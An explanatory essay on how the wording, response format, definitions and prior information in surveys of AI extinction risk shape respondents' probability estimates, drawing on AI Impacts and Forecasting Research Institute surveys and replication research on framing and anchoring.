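# Designing survey questions about AI risk: framing, priming and background information

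## What a survey can measure when it asks for the probability of an AI catastrophe

Surveys of AI risk have asked AI researchers, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public to estimate the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. A survey item that asks for this probability is an extinction question. Statisticians use the term elicitation for getting a person to state a belief as a number by a set procedure. The answers depend on what respondents believe, but also on the wording, the response format, the order of the questions and whatever respondents read beforehand.

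A computer vision researcher who published at a large AI conference last year might get an email inviting her to take a 15-minute survey about the future of AI progress. She has never estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Near the end, the survey asks her for that probability, and she types in an answer and goes back to work.

The vision researcher had no stored number, so she made one while answering. *Response alternatives* (1990), a paper on survey questions, describes the interview as a conversation in which the respondent understands a question, recalls what bears on it, computes an answer and reports it. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz lists much the same tasks in *Self-Reports in Consumer Research* (2003) and adds that people may edit an answer before they give it. For her, understanding the question means deciding what counts as "similarly severe". She might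 then recall a film, an open letter and a remark by a colleague. She has to turn these into a percentage, and she may round it, or raise it from zero because zero looks careless. The questionnaire can influence her at each of these points, so the number she reports depends partly on how the question is asked.

AI Impacts, the research project behind the best-known survey of AI researchers, asks respondents how much they had already thought about what machines smarter than people would mean for society. According to the project's *FAQ* on its methods, the lowest option is described as "I can't remember thinking about this". In the 2023 survey, people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median extinction probability as the whole sample. This is good evidence that enthusiasts for the topic had not inflated the result. But it is also consistent with many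 respondents, whatever their level of interest, making up answers on the spot from the same few cues, and the matching medians don't show how often that happened.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

A respondent's probability can be "unbiased" in three ways. It is faithful if it matches what she already believed, stable if she would have given the same number for any equivalent version of the question, and accurate if it is close to the true chance of the event.

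A survey answer can be faithful to a respondent's belief only if she held one before being asked. In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) review methods for turning experts' knowledge into probability distributions for statistical models. They write that an ideal method would, among other things, accurately reproduce what the expert knows. An engineer who has watched hundreds of pumps fail has knowledge of that kind. The vision researcher may have only an attitude, something like "unlikely, though I wouldn't laugh at it", which is compatible with both 0.1% and 5%. If so, her answer is faithful as long as it doesn't contradict that attitude, and the survey cannot recover a more exact figure because she never had one.

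Stability across wordings is easier to test. In a split-sample experiment, researchers divide respondents at random, give each group a different version of the question, and compare the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did this on several topics in their October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, because they expected wording to matter. Answers to the extinction question were fairly stable, with medians of 5% or 10% depending on the variant, but AI Impacts also mentions another study in which one group's extinction probabilities fell by nearly six orders of magnitude under a different prompt. Even stable answers can be wrong, because the versions of a question can share a flaw.

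The usual methods of checking a forecaster's accuracy don't work for human extinction. To check a weather forecaster, one can collect all the days to which she gave a 5% chance of rain and count whether it rained on about one in twenty. Extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival would provide little evidence about which forecasts were better. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, another gives it 0.1%, and humanity is still here in 2100. The first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.999, a ratio of about 1.05. A reader who started at even odds on which of them had the better estimate would end at roughly 51 to 49 in favor of the second. If the question has no deadline, survival never provides even this much evidence.

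Some indirect checks on accuracy remain. AI Impacts points out that its respondents disagree so widely on many questions that they must each be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined judgement might still be good. One can also look at a forecaster's record on other events, but this assumes that skill at ordinary political forecasts carries over to something without precedent. Grace and colleagues do not claim that their own sample is accurate. They write that AI researchers know the technology but may lack general forecasting skill, and that their predictions are not a "reliable guide to objective truth".

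### Recording an opinion or improving a judgement

Nobody can directly check the accuracy of respondents' estimates, so the right design depends largely on what the people running the survey want to learn. They may want to record what a population thinks now, or to get the best judgement each respondent can reach. These aims require different designs, and much of the argument about "biased" surveys comes from judging a survey designed for one aim by the standard of the other.

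A survey of current opinion needs a sample that resembles the population, a questionnaire short enough for busy people to finish, and respondents who have not been briefed. Any briefing (background given before the question, such as definitions, data, arguments or other people's forecasts) makes respondents slightly less representative of their colleagues, who did not receive it. AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting unbriefed guesses even though they may be rough. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even imprecise guesses can refute that. Second, policy rests on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is deciding. The first reason is strong because it requires only sincere answers. The second also requires some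 accuracy, which is harder to get.

A survey that seeks the best judgement a respondent can reach gives her time and evidence, and perhaps someone to argue with. Her final probability may then differ from anything she would have said at the start. Such a change would be a failure in an opinion poll, but it is the purpose here, so the survey should not be judged by how closely her answer matches her earlier belief. Because her answer now represents people who have done the same work, it cannot be read as the view of the field.

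Much of the evidence on how people answer extinction questions comes from three surveys. The AI Impacts survey (the Expert Survey on Progress in AI) goes to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists rounds in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (1,580). The survey asks when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences may be.

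The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters, who had top records in past forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, they included 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 general experts on existential risk.

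The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated surveys that ask for precise, checkable forecasts of what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have.

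The surveys' different aims show in how much effort they require. The AI Impacts survey takes about fifteen minutes. Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in rationales averaging 92 words. Some of the LEAP questions also included a historical baseline figure, so respondents knew the current trend before they extended it. An opinion poll that did this would be informing the people whose existing opinions it was meant to measure. Asking for more effort is probably sensible when the aim is considered judgement, but minutes and word counts don't show whether the estimates improved.

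### Framing, priming and anchoring

A framing effect is a difference in answers between two wordings of a question that mean the same thing. When an American pollster asked in 1941 whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, 62% of respondents said no. When the question was whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes, even though forbidding a speech is the same as not allowing it.

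Priming means that earlier material makes some ideas come to mind more easily when the respondent answers. Someone who has just watched a report on a plane crash will probably think of it when asked how safe flying is.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen or considered. People who are first asked whether Mount Everest is higher or lower than an implausibly large figure give higher estimates of its height than people who are first asked about a small figure. The number can also come from outside the question. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* lists experiments in which the anchor came from an unrelated task, and others in which people generated it themselves.

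These effects have very different records when other laboratories try to repeat them. The most useful single test is the 2014 "Many Labs" project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, which tried to replicate 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently. They included the allow-or-forbid question and anchoring, which the team tested with questions about Everest, the population of Chicago, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born each day in the United States. The best-known framing experiment also replicated consistently. In it, people choose between two programmes against a deadly disease, and their choice depends on whether the description counts the lives saved or the lives lost.

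Later work on anchoring supports the same conclusion. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of people recruited online, the Everest anchor moved estimates by between 0.74 and 1.19 standard deviations in three separate groups, a large effect by the norms of psychology. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* reports that anchoring persists even when people can look directly at the information they need. It also concludes that anchoring is a universal feature of any estimation task, which one experiment cannot establish. A survey designer can still safely assume that any number printed near an extinction question may influence the answer.

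Priming has fared much worse, at least in the form that made it famous. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes the typical experiment as presenting a cue superficially unrelated to the task and then measuring a change in performance. In the most cited case, from 1996, people who had worked with words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that the effect was large, at 1.04 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.79 in a direct repeat within the original article. In 2012 another team tried to reproduce the effect and could not.

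Such failures are common in social priming research. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* covers 70 close replications of 49 findings. Of these replications, 94% found smaller effects than the originals, and only 17%, or about 12, reached statistical significance in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications that included an original author succeeded, so independent teams can have had almost no successes.

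Earlier questions in a survey can affect answers to later ones. One of the ten effects that the Many Labs project successfully replicated involved question order. Americans in the original 1950 study were more willing to admit reporters from communist countries if they had first said whether those countries should admit American reporters. Klein and colleagues found the effect again with present-day countries and attributed it to a felt duty to treat both sides alike, which is a more deliberate process than an idea springing to mind. The two effects that clearly failed to replicate both involved incidental images, an American flag in a photograph and a faint picture of banknotes behind a page of questions. Designers of AI questionnaires therefore have little reason to fear that an incidental cue, such as a robot in the page header, will change anyone's probability of extinction, but good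 reason to watch relevant content, such as a block of questions about AI disasters placed just before the extinction question.

### What respondents infer from the question itself

Much of Schwarz's work concerns a simpler effect than priming, in which respondents use the question itself as a source of information because they assume the researcher had reasons for designing it that way. If a list of answers runs from low to high, they assume the middle is typical and the ends are extreme, and they choose their own answer accordingly.

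*Response scales* reports the classic demonstration that a scale's range can change people's answers. People stated how much television they watched each day, some on a scale from "up to 30 minutes" to "more than 2.5 hours", others on a scale from "up to 2.5 hours" to "more than 4.5 hours". Those with the lower scale reported less viewing. They also gave a lower estimate of how much the average person watches, so they had drawn a conclusion, possibly a false one, about other people from the scale. This effect, too, was among the ten that replicated in the Many Labs project. The numbers that label a scale also affect answers. In *Rating scales*, 34% of people placed their success in life in the lower half of a scale from 0 to 10, against 13% when the same eleven points ran from −5 to +5. People can read 0 as a lack of success but −5 as outright failure.

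The size of such effects depends on how much people already know. In a comparison reported by Schwarz, respondents said how often they ate red meat. Among adults aged 29 to 40, 24% reported eating it ten or more times a month on a low-frequency scale and 43% on a high-frequency scale. Among those aged 60 to 90, who tend to remember such routine events less well, the figures were 19% and 63%. A researcher using the low-frequency scale would conclude that younger people eat somewhat more red meat, while one using the high-frequency scale would conclude that older people eat far more. Yet the older group's reports of headaches barely differed between the scales (11% and 10%), presumably because people of that age monitor their health closely.

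Respondents also interpret a question in light of the questions around it. When people rated their marriage before rating their life as a whole, the two answers correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.32 in the reverse order, which suggests that they were still thinking about their marriage. When a lead-in announced both questions together, the correlation fell to 0.18, as though people took the second question to mean "apart from your marriage". This part of Schwarz's work is contested. Replication Index argues that he and his co-author Fritz Strack cited the evidence on life satisfaction selectively, and that the case for strong context effects on life satisfaction ratings is weak. The evidence from the scale experiments is stronger.

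None of these experiments asked about a future event, so applying them to AI requires a small inference. People rely on the question most when they can remember least, and no one has any memory of human extinction. The vision researcher looking at an empty answer box is therefore more like the pensioner trying to count last month's steaks than the one who knows exactly how many headaches he had. She may also reason that nobody would ask thousands of scientists about an outcome they considered absurd, and raise her estimate slightly.

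## Wording the outcome, its cause and its time limit

Respondents need to know which event they are estimating the probability of. In September 2026, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the head of a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The same month, AI Impacts published its fourth survey, run in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the median answer to the survey's general extinction question was 10%. But that question had no deadline, and it counted a permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction. A respondent could answer 10% and still think it almost impossible that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years.

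An extinction question has to specify an outcome, a cause and a time limit. Some questions also set a condition, such as "assume human-level AI is built". If a question is vague about any of these, respondents decide for themselves what it means, and the survey averages the probabilities of different events.

### What respondents fill in when the question is vague

A question can describe the outcome so loosely that the answers don't give a probability. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues report that 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic. These figures don't give a probability of extinction, because an optimistic professor may still see a 5% chance of it. In the October 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones also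 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Even a precise definition can cover very different events. In late 2025, researchers at MIT asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk, and the panel judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Because any one of these was enough, a run of software failures that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody could account for the whole 10%. IDM's article also mentions the Persuasion Tournament's estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century. Readers can learn very little from comparing the two figures, since they refer to different events with different deadlines.

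In late spring 2026, according to insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Specifying a death toll leaves little to interpret about the outcome itself, but it excludes a future in which everyone is alive and machines make all the decisions, which some people who worry about AI consider as bad as extinction.

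The severity of the outcome described probably affects answers even when the topic stays the same. Grace and colleagues compare several surveys on AI and employment. In a Gallup poll, 75% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, whereas 47% of the AI researchers surveyed saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in a scenario where near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless. Grace and colleagues suggest that people consider more extreme scenarios less likely. That can only be part of the explanation, because 68% were concerned about "mass unemployment" in another poll, more than the 50% who were concerned about the milder "replacement of jobs" in a YouGov survey. The surveys also differed in who responded and what they rated.

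Vagueness about the cause is harder to notice. If a terrorist group uses a chatbot to design a virus, or a general launches missiles after an AI system issues a false warning, respondents who agree about every fact could still disagree about whether AI "caused" the deaths. A 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues describe, limited the cause to "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems". This wording excludes the terrorist case, though perhaps not the false warning. Of the 327 participants, 36% agreed that such decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question specified an outcome, a cause and a deadline, but it asked about plausibility, and people may disagree about whether a 1% chance is plausible.

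A time limit can change the right answer by a large factor. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction in the next decade, and expects the same risk in each later decade, should give about 65% for the next hundred years (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). If a question has no deadline, one respondent may think of her own lifetime and another of all future time.

Adding a condition to a question limits it to futures in which that condition holds. Suppose a respondent sees a 40% chance that anyone builds human-level AI this century, a 10% chance of extinction if they do, and no risk from AI otherwise. Her probability of extinction from AI this century is 4%, but she should answer 10% to a question that begins "assume human-level AI is built". A newspaper that reports the 10% without the condition overstates her estimate by a factor of 2.5.

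### Three wordings in October 2023

Grace and colleagues tested some of these choices in their October 2023 survey by randomly giving each respondent one of three extinction questions. About half received a general wording, which asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". About a quarter received a control wording, which named the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter received a 100-year wording, which added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full texts, medians and means.

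| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (any AI advances) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control (human inability to control AI) | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year (any AI advances, within 100 years) | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. Only "at least" can be right for the control wording, because if 51% of respondents had given more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

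Strictly speaking, these are not three versions of one question. Grace and colleagues wanted to learn how concerning researchers found different scenarios and what they expected to happen, as well as how much wording matters, so they varied the event itself. A difference between the answers is therefore not automatically a framing effect. But logic dictates an order, and this gives the experiment a built-in check. Any extinction that happens because people cannot control AI also happens because of AI advances. The control wording describes a subset of what the general wording describes, and a subset cannot be more probable than the whole:

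P(general) = P(inability to control AI) + P(other routes) ≥ P(inability to control AI).

Other routes would include a group deliberately using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. AI researchers seem to take such dangers seriously. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, around seven in ten thought the possibility of AI helping dangerous groups obtain tools such as engineered viruses warranted substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These ratings mix likelihood with severity, and an engineered virus need not kill everyone, but they make it unlikely that respondents considered the other routes impossible. The control wording should therefore have got clearly lower answers, but it got higher ones, and the means, taken literally, imply a probability of −3.2% for the other routes.

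Each respondent saw only one wording, so no individual made this mistake. It appears only in the comparison between groups and could be due to chance. The doubled median also makes the difference look larger than it was. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. With the general wording, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the middle respondent fell just below that group and the median was 5%. With the control wording, 51% did, and this difference of four percentage points was enough to raise the median to 10%. A designer who compares wordings should also look at the means and the shares above some threshold.

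### Why naming a cause can raise the answer

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published a theory in 1994 that allows for such reversals. According to their support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, its support s(A). The judged probability of A rather than an alternative B is

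P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A general description leaves many routes unmentioned, and people don't think of all of them. If someone replaces A with an explicit list of two separate routes, A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, that together cover the same ground, the support stays the same or goes up:

s(A) ≤ s(A<sub>1</sub> or A<sub>2</sub>) = s(A<sub>1</sub>) + s(A<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose the phrase "future AI advances causing human extinction" brings to mind one unit of support, against 19 for the belief that nothing of the kind will happen. The respondent answers 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose the words "human inability to control" remind her of an argument she once read and would otherwise have missed, which raises the support to two units. She answers 2/21, or nearly 10%, though she has learned nothing new about AI.

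Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a very similar result in 1983. People thought that an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowns more than a thousand people was more likely than a flood that deadly anywhere in North America. Naming the earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine, much as naming loss of control does for extinction.

The 2023 AI result is weak evidence for support theory, though. The theory's central claim is that the probabilities people give to the parts separately tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. The inequality above allows a single part to get a higher probability than the whole but doesn't require it, so a lower answer to the control wording would have fit the theory equally well.

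Another possible explanation is that some respondents misread the control wording as a conditional question. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound as though the inability is a given and only the chance that extinction follows needs estimating. For example, a respondent who sees a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 25% chance of extinction if they do, should answer 5% (0.20 × 0.25). If she takes the loss of control for granted, she will answer 25%. But about one in six of the 661 respondents would have to make a 20-point error like this to account for the whole 3.2-point difference between the two means.

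Respondents may also have taken the wording as a hint that the researchers consider loss of control a serious possibility, which is the kind of inference Schwarz describes.

A better test would ask two groups about the same event. One group would get the general wording, and the other would get the same wording with "including through human inability to control them" added after "advances". Higher answers in the second group would support Tversky and Koehler, because respondents could not easily read that version as assuming a loss of control.

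The 100-year wording drew lower estimates than the general wording, as it logically should. The mean was 1.8 points lower, and 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general wording. The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Researchers may expect nearly all of the danger within a century, people who received no deadline may have already assumed one, or people who received a deadline may have paid it little attention. A second dated wording, with a limit of 20 years for example, would help to separate these explanations, since someone who attends to the date should nearly always give a lower probability for 20 years than for 100.

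AI Impacts uses the logical order to defend its headline figure. It argues that if some respondents give at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, and others give at least 5% to a more specific version of the problem, one can infer that the whole group gives at least 5% to the risk from all causes at any time. This would be sound if people's answers respected the logic. But by the same reasoning, the 10% median for the control wording implies a median of at least 10% for the general wording, and the people who received the general wording gave a median of 5%. Their direct answers to the general question are better support for the 5% figure.

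### Whether the order of the wordings recurs

The general and control wordings had also produced medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, but with only 149 and 162 respondents. The December 2024 survey is a more useful repeat. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses (10%). After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

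For the general wording, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three wordings, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents answering at least 10% and 26% answering at least 25%. A Czech account, smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10% for the same answers.

These figures don't show whether the control wording again got higher answers than the general one. If about half of the respondents again got the general wording, the other two wordings together must have averaged about 18.1%. This is compatible with a high mean for the control wording and a low one for the 100-year wording, as in 2023, when the two together averaged 16.9%, but it is equally compatible with no difference between the wordings. The median for the general wording did rise, to the level that only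 the control wording had reached before.

A small shift in the answers again moved the median from one round number to the next, this time from 5% to 10% in fourteen months. The overall mean rose only from about 16.6% to 18.2%, and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. A headline saying that researchers had doubled their estimates would therefore be misleading.

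### "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

All three wordings join two outcomes with "or". AI Impacts explains that it is interested in every scenario that effectively ends humanity, not only those in which literally everyone dies. This is reasonable, because if machines took over all important decisions for good and kept a few million people alive, that future would count as a success in a question about extinction alone. The combined probability may be the more useful figure for someone deciding how much effort to put into preventing such outcomes.

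But the combined answer doesn't show how the respondent divides it between extinction and disempowerment. A person who answers 10% may mean 9% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or 0.1% extinction and 9.9% disempowerment, so we know only that they put extinction at no more than 10%. AI Impacts acknowledges this and suspects that the share of literal extinction may be low, because some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments and, in its experience, AI researchers often express more concern about other outcomes. Neither observation is enough to estimate that share, and respondents who write comments may not be typical.

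The word "similarly" adds to the difficulty, because respondents must decide how bad disempowerment has to be to count. A dictator who used AI to rule the world permanently would disempower almost everyone, but a human would still be in charge, and respondents might disagree about whether the "human species" had lost its power. They might also disagree about a future in which people handed over control willingly and lived comfortably.

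AI Impacts also suggests that "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. Extinction may suggest an engineered plague or a war, while disempowerment may suggest a slow transfer of jobs and decisions to machines. If so, adding "disempowerment" to the question widens the outcome and also reminds people of causes they would otherwise have missed. In that case, support theory predicts higher answers even from people who already meant to count disempowerment.

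Differences in wording also make it harder to compare surveys. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, which asked about extinction by 2100, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Grace and colleagues call their results broadly in line with earlier expert surveys, while noting that those surveys differ substantially from each other. The AI experts' 3% is close to the AI Impacts median of 5% from October 2023, but the tournament counted only extinction and set a date, so people with identical beliefs would be expected to give lower answers in the tournament. The two groups of experts could agree completely, or the AI Impacts respondents could be less worried about extinction.

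A survey can keep the broader outcome and still recover most of this information by asking for the combined probability first and then asking what share of it is literal extinction. This adds one question, but it is probably safer than asking for two separate probabilities and adding them, since judgements of separate parts tend to add up to too much. Reports of the combined figure should use the full phrase or a label such as "extinction-level outcomes", and not shorten it to "extinction".

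### All tasks and all occupations

A condition such as "assume human-level AI is built" depends on what respondents understand by human-level AI. AI Impacts defines it in two ways. In its tasks question, it asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In its occupations question, it asks when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore any aspect of the work for which being human is an advantage in itself, as with serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

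An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than full automation of tasks, but in every round of the survey the combined forecast has put it later. The table shows the year by which that forecast reaches a 50% chance for each.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
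|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. In October 2023, 1,714 people answered the tasks question and 774 the occupations question, so neither date depends on a few unusual answers. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022 and the gap between them has narrowed, but in December 2024 it was still more than 50 years.

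Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the answers, but they point out two ways in which the questions differ besides their definitions. Before respondents answered the occupations question, they had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace child psychotherapists before 2150 can hardly say that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2050. The tasks question had no such exercise, so a respondent might never have thought of the tasks that are hardest to automate. Support theory would predict a later date for the occupations question here too, because the exercise spells out ways in which automation could still be incomplete.

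The other difference is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who answered the occupations question could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research, all of which would push the date back. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought such disruptions were quite likely.

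People may also not see an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A surgeon takes responsibility for a patient and reassures the family, and respondents may find it hard to leave this out even when instructed to.

The method of combining answers may enlarge any difference the questions create. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, and in 2023 they treated "never" as 100 million years. If 30% of respondents say "never", the average reaches 50% only when the other 70% average about 71%, which may take decades longer. These answers hardly delay the date at which the average reaches 10%. The published dates fit this pattern. In October 2023 the 10% dates for tasks and occupations were 2027 and 2037, ten years apart, while the 50% dates were 69 years apart. The 69-year gap therefore probably comes more from respondents who think full automation is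 extremely remote than from respondents generally expecting it to take seven decades longer for occupations.

A survey could measure the effect of each known difference separately by using four versions of the occupations question, with and without the questions on single jobs, and with and without the assumption about science. Until someone runs that survey, the gap shows only that an apparently harmless definition, together with the questions and assumptions that accompany it, can move a forecast by more than half a century.

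Asking respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science would be a particular problem in a question about extinction, because that assumption arguably also rules out many of the AI disasters that respondents are meant to consider.

The definition of human-level AI also affects any extinction question that has both a condition and a deadline. Suppose a survey asks for the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that someone eventually builds AI able to do all human work. Under the December 2024 forecast, a respondent who thinks in terms of tasks expects such AI around 2042, which leaves almost sixty years for it to do harm. A respondent who thinks in terms of occupations expects it around 2098, which leaves two years. Their answers could differ widely even if they agreed on how dangerous the AI would be in any given year. The designer can prevent this by stating a year in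 the condition ("assume that by 2050 machines can do every task...") or by counting the time limit from when the AI arrives ("within 50 years of that point").

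## Choosing the response format: percentages, odds, answer lists and dates

A survey can ask respondents to type a percentage, complete the phrase "1 in ___", pick an answer from a list or name a year. The format can greatly affect their answers, even though 5% and 1 in 20 are the same probability. In one pair of surveys about human extinction, the same people gave answers that differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the format.

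### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran these surveys as part of its work on the Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The first survey reached 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to an account by Bridget Williams and the institute. Respondents typed their answers as percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

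Both figures fell between those of the tournament's two groups. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause and the median expert 6%. For AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. When the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez asked the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, about the result in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), he said his first thought was that the institute could have skipped the specialists and "just asked random people on the internet".

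The institute then surveyed the same people again. This time it showed them ten familiar events with known probabilities as reference points, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X to give a "1 in X" chance of each catastrophe.

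| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after reference events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratios come from dividing one X by the other (15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000 and 30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000). By comparison, the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about eight on extinction from AI, though their disagreement has attracted far more attention.

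The institute changed the format and added the reference events at the same time, so this result doesn't prove that asking for odds produces much lower answers than asking for percentages, although some readers have taken it as proof. Respondents were also answering for a second time. If someone has said 5% and the researchers ask her again, this time with a list of very small probabilities, she might reasonably conclude that they thought her first answer was too high.

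Separating these effects would take four randomly chosen groups, none of which had answered before. Two would give percentages and two would complete "1 in X". In each pair, only one group would see reference events, and these would have to be in the same format as its answers. For example, the group giving percentages would read that lightning kills about 0.0003% of people. A fifth group could complete "1 in X" after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). If its answers stayed near 5%, the very small numbers in the original list probably caused the drop.

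### Do percentages inflate small beliefs, or do reference events shrink them?

One explanation is that people asked for a percentage report very low probabilities as much larger numbers. Karger told Rodriguez that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then answered "maybe like 15%". She may have meant little more than that the chance was low, since 15 is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100.

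Research on how people read risks suggests an effect in the same direction. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally consider a "5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20". If that also holds when people choose the number themselves, a mildly worried respondent will express her worry with a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement similarly remarked that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of extinction and 1 in 1,000 like a high one. But the research is mostly about interpreting numbers, and it gives no reason to expect an effect anywhere near a factor of 750,000.

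Percentages also don't prevent people from giving very small answers. The same members of the public gave a median estimate of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030, and 1% for 2050. So at least half were willing to type several decimal places when the deadline was close, which is hard to explain if the percentage format had made them think in whole numbers.

The competing explanation is that respondents anchored on the reference events. In follow-up work, the institute removed the least likely events from the list and asked the public again. Several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list, so their answers depended on where the list stopped. Karger said they may have been badly calibrated, or may have been trying to say the risk was very low.

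The very low answers look doubtful for another reason. A median of 1 in 15 million means that the typical respondent thought human extinction by 2100 less likely than a random baby becoming president. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a rough estimate of about 1 in a million for the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets in the next hundred years, counting permanent collapse as well as extinction. Even so, an estimate for all causes together shouldn't be many times lower than a reasonable estimate for one of the least worrying causes, so there is little reason to treat 1 in 15 million as the public's real belief and 5% as the mistake.

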